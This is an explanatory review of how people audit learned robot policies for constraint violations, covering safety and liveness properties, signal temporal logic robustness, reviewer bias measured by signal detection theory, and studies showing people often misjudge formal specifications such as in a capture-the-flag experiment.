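# Can people catch constraint violations in learned robot policies?

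## What is a person checking when they audit a learned robot policy?

A robot policy is the rule a robot uses to choose its next action from its sensor readings. Engineers once wrote most policies by hand, but a learned policy is a neural network trained on recorded human demonstrations, by trial and error against a numerical reward, or both. Auditing a policy means examining its behaviour, before the robot goes to work or between periods of work, to judge whether it stays within limits that apply regardless of what else the robot achieves. People do much of this judging, and in *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) see a growing need for policies that people can check as learned controllers spread through autonomous systems.

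For example, the owner of a robot arm that clears cups from a table might require that its gripper never come within 0.5 m of a person sitting nearby. This requirement is a constraint. One run of the policy from start to finish is a rollout, and the positions, joint angles and distances recorded over time are its trajectory. If the gripper comes within 0.5 m of the person at any moment, the rollout contains a violation, even if every cup reaches the sink.

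An engineer could look through a hand-written controller for the line of code that enforces the half-metre. A network has no such line, only millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can point to the one that stands for "distance to the person". Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, the predecessor of Hurley and colleagues' paper, write that most or all of the numbers in a written logical rule have a meaning, while the weights in a deep network have none or lose it quickly away from the input and output layers. The network's responses to some scenes are also a poor guide to its responses to others. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, list poor generalisation to unfamiliar settings and vulnerability to contrived inputs among the well-known weaknesses of learned policies. Auditors therefore work from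 behaviour, or from a written statement of which behaviour is acceptable.

### Safety, liveness and unsafe success

In computer science, a safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Keeping 0.5 m away is a safety requirement, and getting the cups into the sink is a liveness requirement. An arm that never moves commits no safety violations but clears no cups, so an auditor who counts only violations will rank it at least as high as any robot that does the task.

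The opposite mistake is more common in robotics, where researchers mostly report how often the robot finished the task. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretrained policies on a simulated arm across 97 tasks, each with at least one direct but unsafe way to reach the goal and at least one safe way. In one task, the arm has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle stands on top of the can. A policy that goes straight for the can topples the bottle, but an ordinary success check still counts the run as a success because it looks only at whether the can reached the plate. Luo and colleagues call this "unsafe success" and report that completed tasks frequently included a safety violation. They score completion and violation separately, and warn that a low violation rate may come from a policy that rarely acts or that fails before it gets to the dangerous part.

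To avoid rewarding inactive policies, *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) counts violations per occasion on which a rule applies, such as unstable grasps per grasp, instead of per run. A policy that rarely picks anything up then gets no credit for rarely dropping things. Across seven large pretrained policies in two simulators, the paper found that higher task success did not necessarily go with safer execution. An auditor can therefore infer little from a policy's task success about whether it obeys constraints such as keeping a safe distance.

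### Checking against the rule and checking the rule

Software engineers distinguish verification from validation. *A Framework for Test and Analysis* (Pezzè and Young, 2008) defines verification as comparing a system with its specification, a written statement of what it should do, and validation as comparing the system, or the specification itself, with what people need. Measuring whether the gripper stayed 0.5 m away is verification. Asking whether 0.5 m is enough when the gripper holds a full kettle, or whether the distance should be measured from the kettle or the elbow, is validation. A good specification should leave nothing to disagree about, but Pezzè and Young observe that validation necessarily involves human judgement, and with it misunderstanding and disagreement.

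Robot laboratories often work without a good specification. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes three of its authors watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. Afterward the robot wavered over the table for a few seconds, set the cup down and knocked it over. Two of them counted the run as a failure and the third counted it as a success. The paper recommends writing out the success criterion in advance, including details such as placing the cup on the table without tipping it. It also recommends having one person write the criterion and another apply it, because that makes gaps easier to notice.

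Even a precise criterion depends on choices. Luo and colleagues count a contact only if its force exceeds 0.1 newtons and it lasts for several frames. They also keep the simulation running for five seconds after the task succeeds, since an orange dropped onto a plate from too high can pass the success check and then roll off. With a higher force threshold or an earlier cut-off, some trajectories would change from violating to clean. An auditor who accepts the verdicts also accepts these choices, even if nobody has mentioned them.

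People can also validate a specification before any robot runs. Siu and colleagues showed participants a grid-based game of capture the flag and a set of formal rules for the blue team's movements, then asked whether following the rules would always produce a win. To win, the blue team had to avoid the red agents (safety) and fetch the flag and bring it home (liveness). The rules were valid only if at least one plan satisfied them and every such plan won. People often misjudge logical rules like these, even though the rules are exact and fairly short.

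### The three questions

Overseeing a learned robot policy can mean judging whether a particular rollout broke a constraint, whether the policy could ever break one, or whether to intervene now. These judgments require different evidence, and a person who makes one well may be little help with the others.

The easiest question to answer is whether a given rollout broke a constraint, because the evidence is finite and already exists. The difficulty is perceptual, since a reviewer has to judge a distance of half a metre from a video or spot a brief lapse in a long recording. The question is also narrower than the ones robot researchers usually put to people. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, in which people compare two trajectories, draw a curve of progress over the length of a recording, take over the controls during a run,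 or judge whether an artificially generated rollout ends as the real one would have. A comparison shows which trajectory the person prefers, but not whether either one violated the constraint.

It is much harder to check whether the policy could ever break a constraint. The claim that it never does covers every starting position, every movement the person might make and every kind of lighting. A single rollout in which the gripper comes to 0.4 m from the person refutes that claim, but no number of clean rollouts can prove it, because the next one may differ. Pezzè and Young call testing an optimistic technique because it can accept a faulty system. Their example is a function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers, which has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly six centuries (the book's figure of 30,000 years is an arithmetic error). An arm with a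 camera has vastly more possible inputs.

Clean rollouts are statistical evidence that a policy rarely violates the constraint. If a policy violates it in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate, which is about 3% after 100 clean runs and about 1% after 300. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes roughly 30,000 clean runs, which is seldom practical on a physical robot.

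Even those figures hold only if the test runs resemble later runs. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four fixed starting layouts. After their laboratory was reorganised, it succeeded in none of 8 runs from the same layouts. They suspected a change in the surroundings that the layouts did not capture. The policy failed at its task rather than violating a safety constraint, but nothing suggests that a policy's compliance with a constraint is any less sensitive to its surroundings.

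Formal verification seeks to prove mathematically that every possible execution satisfies the specification. Such a proof, where available, would settle whether the policy can violate a constraint. Some methods divide the world into a finite set of states and explore them all, but the number of states grows very rapidly with the complexity of the scene. Others compute an outer boundary around everything the robot could reach and check that it stays clear of the forbidden region. Manganaris and colleagues report that methods which push such boundaries forward step by step have succeeded mostly in small simulations of systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars, because they need highly accurate models of how the system moves. Other proof methods scale better but cover a narrower range of requirements.

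A less demanding alternative is falsification, which searches for a starting state that leads to a violation. It needs fewer assumptions about the network and works on more realistic systems, but failing to find a violation doesn't guarantee that none exists. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) also covers two related tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. The word "validation" in the title is loose, because the survey deals with systems whose safety properties someone has already specified. An auditor who receives the result of a falsification search still has to judge whether it covered the right starting states.

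A supervisor watches the policy while it runs and decides whether to stop it or take over. That decision depends on what the robot will do next. Suppose the distance between gripper and person, read once a second, goes 1.2 m, 0.8 m, 0.4 m, 0.9 m. Nothing has gone wrong at the second reading, but the supervisor has to act then, because the gripper moved 0.4 m closer in the last second and at that speed will be 0.4 m away in another second. By the third reading, the question is whether a violation has already occurred, and the answer is much less useful. But if the supervisor stops the arm every time it approaches the person, the arm will never clear the table.

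Wan and colleagues divide the methods for this situation by whether the person or a program decides when the person should step in. In human-gated systems, the person watches throughout and takes over at will. In robot-gated systems, a program signals for help, for instance when the scene is unfamiliar or failure looks likely, and one such system keeps interruptions within a fixed limit. The person supplies the correction in both cases, but only human-gated systems depend on the person noticing that one is needed.

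### Writing the constraint as a formula

To score people's answers, a researcher needs to know which rollouts violate the constraint, so the constraint must be exact enough for a computer to check. Much of the literature uses temporal logic, which adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". The two main ones are "always" (□ or G), which requires a condition to hold at every step, and "eventually" (◇ or F), which requires it to hold at some step. Real rollouts end, so "eventually" means before the end of the rollout.

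Signal temporal logic (STL) applies these operators to measured quantities and lets the writer attach a time window. With d for the distance in metres and readings at seconds 0 to 3, the arm's constraint is

□[0,3] (d ≥ 0.5)

and the complete job might be □(d ≥ 0.5) ∧ ◇(cups in sink), safety and liveness joined by "and". Operators also nest. Huang and colleagues use □(released → ◇ settled), which requires that every object the robot lets go of come to rest at some point afterwards.

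STL gives a yes-or-no verdict and also a number, the robustness, which measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or breaks the formula. For a single reading it is the margin over the limit. For "always" it is the smallest margin, since one bad moment is enough to break the rule, and for "eventually" the largest. The four readings above work out like this:

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Margin over 0.5 m |
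|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The robustness of "always at least 0.5 m" is min(0.7, 0.3, −0.1, 0.4) = −0.1. The negative sign means the rollout contains a violation, and the gripper came 10 cm too close. If the formula had used ◇ ("eventually") instead of □ ("always"), the robustness would be the maximum, 0.7, and the same rollout would pass. The average distance, 0.825 m, is also above the limit despite the violation. The gripper may have come closer than 0.4 m between the four samples.

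The size of a robustness score is harder to interpret than its sign. Kress-Gazit and colleagues evaluated six policies for pushing a bowl of fake fruit across a table, with the preference that the robot not touch the table while pushing. Their formula was □((contact > 100) → (z > 0.25)), where "contact" is a sensor reading and z is the height of the robot's hand. Without contact, the sensor reads about 20, which is 80 below the threshold where the height condition applies, so rollouts with no contact score about 80. Rollouts in which the robot pushed the bowl score slightly above or below zero, because the score then depends on the height margin, which is a small number in the units used for z. The highest scores on the chart therefore belong to runs in which the robot never touched the bowl, and a reader who treated robustness as a general measure of quality would pick the wrong policy.

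Once someone has written the formula, a monitor (a program that reads a trajectory and reports whether the constraint holds) can compute all this if it has the distances. A simulator gives exact distances. On a physical robot, they have to come from sensors or trained classifiers, and a person checks by eye where those are missing or doubtful.

### An early proposal for human audits

Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, was among the first to sketch an audit based on this kind of observation. After training, the robot performs each task on a list. A pool of human auditors divides every trajectory into time segments and gives each segment a tick if it is both safe and in line with human preferences, and a cross otherwise. The marks are combined across segments and auditors in a specification sheet that comes with the robot, which the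 buyer uses to decide which jobs to give it. In the paper's illustration, one task scores 0.87 ± 0.11 and another 0.52 ± 0.08, where the spread reflects differences among auditors. In a more ambitious version, the auditors also watch the training and change the reward whenever they see something they dislike.

Bharadhwaj says the scheme is not practical as it stands, chiefly because nobody will sit with a robot through hours or days of training, and because the auditors would need a stock of sensible replacement rewards. The sheet's score is also a fraction of ticks, which is an average, while checking that a constraint always holds requires a minimum. If each reading of the cup-clearing arm counts as one stretch, the rollout scores 0.75 despite containing a violation, and over a hundred stretches a single collision with the person would still leave a score of 0.99. Because the single mark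 combines safety with preference, a buyer cannot tell whether a low score means that the robot is dangerous or merely clumsy. The sheet also summarises only the rollouts that the auditors saw, while the buyer wants to know what the policy might do in a different kitchen.

### Scoring the reviewer

The proposal also treats the auditors' marks as correct. In experiments on human checking, by contrast, the researcher already knows which rollouts contain violations and measures how well people find them.

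Suppose a reviewer examines 200 rollouts, 100 with a violation and 100 without, and flags 60 of the violating ones and 20 of the clean ones. The hit rate H is 0.60 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.20. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, converts these rates into separate measures of the reviewer's ability and caution. It assumes that each rollout gives the reviewer an impression of wrongness, and that the reviewer flags the rollout if this impression exceeds a personal threshold. The strength of the impressions follows a bell curve for each type of rollout, with a higher average for violating rollouts but some overlap between the curves. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, define sensitivity, d′, as the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations.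 At d′ = 0 the reviewer cannot tell violating rollouts from clean ones. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Z(0.60) is 0.253 and Z(0.20) is −0.842. So d′ = 0.253 + 0.842, about 1.10, and c = −0.5 × (0.253 − 0.842), about 0.29. A positive c means that the reviewer demands a good deal of evidence before flagging, and so leans towards passing.

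Accuracy doesn't show that bias. The reviewer classified 60 violating and 80 clean rollouts correctly, which is 140 of 200, or 70%. A colleague who flags 80 of the violating rollouts and 40 of the clean ones also gets 140 right and has the same d′, but a c of −0.29. Their accuracy is equal, even though the reviewer misses 40 violations and the colleague misses 20.

Which lean is better depends on what the errors cost and on how common violations are. Douer and Meyer give the best threshold as a ratio β, the likelihood of an impression if there was a violation divided by its likelihood if there was none:

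β* = [(1 − P) / P] × [(V_TN − V_FP) / (V_TP − V_FN)]

P is the share of cases with a violation. The V terms are the values of correctly passing (TN), wrongly flagging (FP), correctly flagging (TP) and wrongly passing (FN). In this model β = e^(d′ × c), which is about 1.4 for the first reviewer. If violating and clean cases are equally common, that threshold is right only if a false alarm is about 1.4 times as bad as a missed violation. Few people would weigh the two errors that way for an arm working next to a person.

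If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best β is 0.1 and c should be about −2.1. A reviewer with the same d′ would then catch nearly all the violations but also flag about 94 of every 100 clean rollouts. Moving the threshold cannot make up for weak sensitivity. When an auditor flags nearly everything, whoever reads the flags still has to separate the violations from the clean rollouts.

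Such shifts in caution do occur without a significant change in accuracy. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a given theme ran through a set of 16 words, with or without help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But the groups that received the system's recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme, with a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no more stable. Judging word themes is very different from auditing robots, so the effects may differ in size, but a study of robot auditing that reports only accuracy could still miss a similar shift.

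How much we can infer from a clean record also depends on the reviewer's hit rate. The earlier calculation gave a plausible violation rate of up to 3% after 100 clean rollouts, assuming the rollouts really were clean. If a reviewer with a 60% hit rate judges the rollouts, and every flag proves false on a careful second look, the same calculation gives up to about 5%.

Another weakness of accuracy as a measure is that the meaning of a score depends on the answers offered. If a test offers only "violation" and "no violation", a person who guesses at random gets half right on average. Siu and colleagues offered three answers (valid, invalid because no plan can satisfy the rules, and invalid because some permitted plan loses), so a random guesser would get a third right. But half of their 60 cases had valid rules, so a person who answered "valid" every time would score 50% over the full set.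 A score of 45% on such a test is better than random guessing but worse than always answering "valid".

Merging the two kinds of "invalid" afterwards does not remove the problem. Someone guessing at random among the three answers picks an "invalid" one two times in three, whatever the rules are. Their hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 0.67, which gives a d′ of zero and a c of −0.43. This apparent lean towards flagging comes entirely from offering two "invalid" answers and only one "valid" one.

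## Can people tell from a policy's written rules whether it is safe?

Even a large number of rollouts without a violation cannot prove that a policy always keeps its distance from people, but a written rule that governs every rollout might. Many researchers therefore propose expressing a robot's behaviour as a logical formula, a decision tree or plain text, so that people can check it by reading. An auditor who understands the rule could judge, before the robot moves, what it will do in situations that nobody has filmed.

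Such rules can be produced in different ways. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, search for temporal-logic formulas that describe an agent's behaviour. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, train a policy that they can convert into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the scene that ends in an action. LIMP, a robot system described in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), instead translates a person's instruction into a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), and a planner then constructs behaviour that satisfies it. LTL has the same "always" and "eventually" as STL, but applies them to true-or-false statements, such as "the cup is in the sink", instead of measured quantities.

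The case for reading the rules is strongest when a planner builds the robot's behaviour from them. The plan is then certain to satisfy the formula, provided the system has matched the words to the right objects and the robot's actions work as modelled. Somebody still has to check that the formula expresses what the person wanted, and *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* relies on inspecting the translation to do so. A few lines of logic take less time to inspect than a thousand videos, and a reader can interpret the numbers in them. For example, the owner of the cup-clearing arm can find the 0.5 in □(d ≥ 0.5), decide it is too small for a robot holding a kettle, and change it.

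A formula that an algorithm infers from recorded behaviour offers less assurance, because it describes only the recorded rollouts. The policy may depart from it in the next rollout, so a person could understand the formula perfectly and still be wrong about what the robot will do.

Both routes require people to work out what a set of rules allows. Siu and colleagues quote a formula that another team's algorithm learned from data. If z stays below 1.69 from step 470 to step 491, the formula requires v_y to be at least 3.31 from step 473 to step 490. Otherwise, y must fall below 10.54 at some point between steps 473 and 491. Every symbol has a definite meaning, but a reader who has translated them all still doesn't know whether a machine that obeys the formula is safe.

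### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues tested how well people can make that last step. Their 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the branch of computer science that specifies systems mathematically and proves things about them. Participants rated their own familiarity with formal methods, and the researchers lowered a rating when the participant's explanation didn't support it. After these adjustments, 13 participants counted as familiar with formal methods and 49 did not.

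Participants first learned the game and the notation, with practice questions and feedback. Each then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. A case consisted of a starting layout on a grid and a specification for the blue team's plans. Some layouts had red agents, which never moved. Participants chose "valid" or one of the two kinds of "invalid", and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best scorer earned another $25.

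The specification appeared as a raw STL formula, as English text with one condition per line and nested parts indented, or as a decision tree. The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting. The authors consider them simple compared with the rules that all but the most basic mobile robots would need.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Someone who always answered "valid" would get 15 right on average and could earn nearly a dollar more than the average participant, excluding the bonus.

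Scores depended heavily on whether the specification was valid. Participants were right more often than wrong when it was valid (Cohen's d = 0.82), but wrong more often than right when it permitted a loss (d = −1.12). Cohen's d expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. It is different from d′, which measures sensitivity. Siu and colleagues call the pattern an affirmation bias, a tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is.

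Participants were right on more than half of the valid cases. Since valid and invalid cases were equally common and overall accuracy was 45%, they must have been right on fewer than about 40% of the invalid ones. Someone picking among the three answers at random would be right on a third of each, so this difference is stronger evidence of a bias than the −1.12 alone, because a random guesser would also get two in three invalid cases wrong. The accuracy on valid cases does not show much understanding, since someone who understood nothing but answered "valid" 60% of the time would get 60% of them right.

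The answer format may partly explain the low score on invalid cases. A participant who suspected a fault but chose the wrong kind of "invalid" got no credit, although an auditor who made the same mistake would still have stopped the robot.

### Stopping at the first good plan

Siu and colleagues suggest that participants were satisficing, which means accepting the first option that is good enough instead of examining them all. Participants would have looked for one winning plan and approved the specification once they found it.

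An example on a smaller board than theirs shows how this goes wrong. The blue robot moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and loses if it enters a red agent's square.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | | | Red B | | |
| Middle row | Home | | Red A | | Flag |
| Bottom row | | | | | |

The specification is

□(not on Red A's square) ∧ ◇(at flag ∧ ◇ at home)

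which requires the robot to avoid Red A always, and at some point to reach the flag and later be home. A reader looks for a way to win. The robot can go down to the bottom row, pass below both red agents, take the flag and come back the same way. That plan takes 12 moves, satisfies the formula and wins, so the reader answers "valid".

But the formula doesn't include Red B. A plan that goes along the top row also satisfies it and runs into Red B. The top and bottom routes are equally long, so a planner that looks for the shortest permitted plan could choose either. Only a quarter of the shortest permitted round trips go along the bottom in both directions, and the rest run into Red B at least once.

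The specification is invalid because it allows blue to lose, and participants did badly on this type of case. Each condition listed is sensible, but one is missing. Adding □(not on Red B's square) would fix it. To notice the omission, the reader would have to ask how blue could lose while obeying the rules, rather than how blue could win.

The experiment cannot confirm that people reasoned this way, because participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating for each case but did not report which plans they had considered. A person who searched for a losing plan and failed to find one would also have answered "valid". An aid that prompts people to look for losing plans would help those who had not looked, but would do little for those who had looked and found none. The authors also point to older psychological findings that people take longer to process negative information, tend to avoid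 the effort, and favour the status quo.

### Familiarity, format and confidence

Experts had only a small advantage. Familiarity with formal methods predicted correct answers in the statistical model (p < 0.001), but its rank correlation with score was 0.28, which leaves more than 90% of the variation in rank unexplained. Education was also significant in the model (p = 0.014), though its simple correlation with score was not. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods did not differ significantly from the other 49 in how often they chose each answer, but with so small a group, the test could have detected only a large difference.

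Neither the format nor the complexity of the specification had a significant effect. Unfamiliar symbols can't be the only problem, because the text version translated them all into English. Participants made slightly more errors with the more complex specifications, and Siu and colleagues think stronger factors may have masked a real effect. Participants tended to say they preferred the text, although they did no better with it.

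Participants were barely more confident when they were correct (d = 0.09). In the familiar group, confidence was very high and did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. An auditor who sought a second opinion only when unsure would catch hardly more mistakes than one who picked cases at random.

The authors conclude that the results are strong evidence against the claim that formal specifications are inherently interpretable enough for validation. They do not offer 45% as an estimate of how well people would do in the field.

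### A claim that nobody had tested

The claim that people can interpret formal specifications was common. Siu and colleagues searched Web of Science for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined "temporal logic" with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 papers they found, 25 made the claim. Three of the 25 cited social-science research in support, but none built such research into its method. None of the 25 had anyone other than its authors interpret the specifications that the method produced. A single search of one database will miss some papers, but this result suggests that the field assumed the notation was readable instead of measuring whether it was.

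*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) still describes temporal logic as compact and interpretable. But *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) says that people without training in formal methods will struggle to tell whether a generated formula matches the requirement. It proposes giving each formula a short explanation that links parts of the requirement to parts of the formula, and also discusses drawing the formula as a timeline.

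*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) reports that the hoped-for gain in readability has not yet been measured, and describes a planned experiment to measure it. Some questions will have no answer in the specification, and one specification will contain a deliberately wrong clause, to catch readers who answer from memory instead of from the specification.

In *SpecSyn* (2026), seventeen graduate students with programming experience rated how much various specifications helped them understand a program. They gave specifications from the SpecSyn tool about the same ratings as the reference versions. These ratings measure how clear a specification seems. They are weak evidence that the students understood the specifications correctly, because confidence had little relation to correctness in the capture-the-flag study.

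### How trained readers go wrong

In *Evaluating formal specifications*, Vinter (1998) had already tested people who knew Z, a formal notation that describes a system's states and operations using sets and logic. People make systematic errors with "if", "not" and similar words in ordinary language, and Vinter investigated whether they make the same errors in Z. The results suggested that people's reasoning about the formulas varied with the subject matter, whether the statements were positive or negative, and the reader's experience.

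Siu and colleagues summarise this work as showing that trained computer scientists often fell back on everyday reasoning, particularly when a specification referred to real things. One example is matching bias, where people treat a case as relevant because it shares words with the rule, even if the rule doesn't apply to it. In the flag example, a reader with this bias would check for encounters with Red A, which the formula names, and could easily miss Red B.

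Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested 25 students who were two-thirds of the way through a course on Z, a formal specification language. Most questions that tested understanding gave a small specification and some input, and asked for the result. The students answered 89% correctly when the difficulty lay in the symbols and 79% when it lay in an "if … then" condition. They scored 83% on a single condition, but only 66% when one condition was nested inside another. Although the authors rated the group's skills as quite high, its lowest score was 63%, on incomplete operations, such as one with a precondition that did not cover every situation.

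For temporal logic, the main evidence comes from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022). Two of its authors had attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while briefly introducing linear temporal logic (LTL). Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, noticed the mistake. The team then surveyed students in an applied logic course and 29 researchers who had worked with or learned about LTL. When translating formulas into English, students got 23% and 24% of the answers wrong in two successive years, and researchers got 15% wrong. When translating English into formulas, both student groups got 47% wrong and researchers got 28% wrong.

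A common misreading was to supply an "always" that wasn't there. This matters more for safety than some other misreadings because it makes a rule seem stricter than it is. In LTL, a condition without □ applies only to the first moment. If someone writes the cup-clearing arm's constraint as d ≥ 0.5 and forgets the □, the rollout with distances of 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9 m satisfies it, because the first reading is 1.2. A reader who mentally adds the "always" will approve a rule that protects the bystander only at the first reading.

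People also often misread "until". In LTL, "x until y" requires y to happen eventually, but many people think it can hold even if y never happens. Half of the students in one round and 9 of 11 in another made this mistake when translating formulas into English. They think the rule permits more than it does, so they may reject a sound specification or misjudge whether the robot has to finish its job. This misreading alone should not lead them to overlook a dangerous plan.

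In a third example, similar to the missing opponent, the formula requires that whenever a red light is on, it be off at the next step and on again at the step after that. A light that never comes on satisfies this formula, because nothing triggers the condition, but eight answers described the formula as a light that blinks forever. These readers had imagined only the typical run, in which the light does come on. Greenman and colleagues see this as a kind of confirmation bias, and suggest that people might have avoided the error if the question had also asked for one run that satisfies the formula and one that does not.

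### One trajectory or every permitted trajectory

The trained readers scored much higher than 45%, but most of their tasks were easier. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) compared several tasks in further surveys. In the matching task, people saw a formula and one trace (the LTL term for a trajectory) and decided whether the trace satisfied the formula. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

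| Respondents | Match one trace | Describe a formula | Write a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students of self-programming agents, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students of the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers around a specialist symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Embedded-systems students, textbook only | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| The same class, around a lecture on LTL | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The questions varied by group, so results in the same column are not directly comparable. Within each group, however, the matching questions had the fewest errors. Researchers with deep expertise in temporal logic still got one in twelve of these wrong, although some answered under time pressure at a conference.

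Matching is easier because the reader can follow a procedure that ends. The 12-move plan along the top row of the example board, for instance, visits 13 squares, counting the start. Once the reader has confirmed that none of them is Red A's, that the seventh is the flag and that the last is home, they know the plan satisfies the formula.

To judge the specification, the reader has to consider plans that nobody has written down. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4¹² sequences of 12 moves, or almost 17 million. Many leave the board and most never reach the flag, but far too many remain to list, and the formula also permits longer plans. The reader therefore has to reason about plans in general, for example by noticing that every route to the flag crosses column 3 and checking what the rule forbids there. Nothing in the formula points to that check. If someone drew the top-row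 plan on the board, however, the reader would see the collision immediately and could conclude that the formula is faulty because it accepts this plan.

Even in matching, people seem to find it harder to recognise that a trace does not satisfy a formula than that it does. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the matching answers from the three rounds of *Little Tricky Logic* that included such questions. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every case but one, and the exception involved traces that did not satisfy the formula. The same weakness appeared in capture the flag, but the comparison is loose because the *Little Tricky Logic* respondents had training and chose between two answers rather than three.

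### Do better formats help?

Some studies, unlike the capture-the-flag experiment, have found that presentation makes a large difference. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (Luo and Liu, 2024) splits long formulas into levels. The top level gives the order of the main subtasks, and lower levels define each subtask. For a robot arm that sorts blocks, the top level might put subtasks 1, 2 and 3 in order, while a lower level defines subtask 1 as picking up the circle and putting it in its place.

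Participants read a formula and chose which of four English instructions matched it. They were right in 86.3% of cases with the hierarchical version and 65.0% with the ordinary one, and took an average of 47 seconds instead of 78. The study is small and its design inflates the scores. The researchers recruited 25 people with STEM backgrounds, then excluded those with low accuracy, which left 20. The two formulas in a pair were also not exactly equivalent, so a difference in content may explain part of the gap. More important for auditing, the right answer was always among the four options, so a reader could find it by recognising the intended task without considering what else the formula would permit.

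Tambwekar and colleagues had 231 online participants watch short clips of a simulated car on a highway and predict its next actions, first without help and then with the car's policy in front of them. Each group saw the policy in a different format, either a decision tree, ordinary text, simplified text with indentation, or a program made of if-else statements. People with the tree got over one more prediction right, out of four, than people with either kind of text. But participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, so, as in the capture-the-flag study, people did not do best with the format they preferred. People with little computing experience, however, predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program.

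Predicting the next action is closer to matching one trajectory than to judging a whole policy. Before making predictions, each participant watched a longer video in which the car either reached the finish line or crashed. Both videos came from the same policy, so the rules participants later read could lead to a crash. Nobody asked them whether the rules could do so. That would have been hard to tell from the tree, which gives the car's action in each situation but not what the other cars will do next.

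Siu and colleagues suggest letting readers choose the valid specification from several, instead of accepting or rejecting one, and showing them example runs beside the rules. They also recommend training people to look for broken rules. Hurley and colleagues tested training in 2024.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* goes further by not requiring the user to read or write a formula. The user knows what the robot should do but cannot write it in logic, and only has to accept or reject single runs. In the paper's example, the user accepts a run in which a pickup precedes a delivery and rejects one in which both happen at the same step. The program's current guess is that every pickup must be followed by a delivery at some later step. The program finds a run (pickup, pickup, deliver) on which this guess disagrees with other formulas that fit the answers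 so far. The user rejects the run, which rules out the guess. Someone reading the guess as a formula might well have missed that it allowed a second pickup before the first delivery.

In the flag example, the method could compare the faulty rule with one that also forbids Red B's square, and show the user a plan along the top row. But if none of the candidate formulas mentions Red B, no comparison between them will depend on that square, and the user may never see the losing plan.

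## Does practice or training make people better at spotting unsafe rules?

In the 2023 capture-the-flag experiment, participants could approve a specification without working out any path it allowed. Hurley and colleagues tested whether people judge specifications better when they have to draw such paths first. Educators call this active learning, because students do something with the material instead of only reading or hearing it. (In machine learning, the term refers to a program that chooses which examples people should label.) Hurley and colleagues cite a 2014 review of 225 studies, which found that active learning raised students' performance in science and engineering courses and lowered failure rates.

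### Drawing trajectories before judging

The 55 participants were mostly volunteers from the general public, with a few invited for their expertise in formal methods. Each participant judged ten specifications, each with its own map. The blue robot won if it reached the goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. The red players never moved. Participants answered "valid" if they thought every trajectory the specification allowed would win, and "invalid" if they thought any could lose. They earned $15 plus $2 for each correct answer.

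One group only judged, while two other groups had to support each verdict with drawings on the map. They had to draw three trajectories that satisfied the specification and won to answer "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost to answer "invalid". In one of these groups, a monitor rejected any drawing that broke the specification. After three rejections in a row, a participant could give up and guess, but the researchers counted the guess as wrong. The other drawing group received no such feedback.

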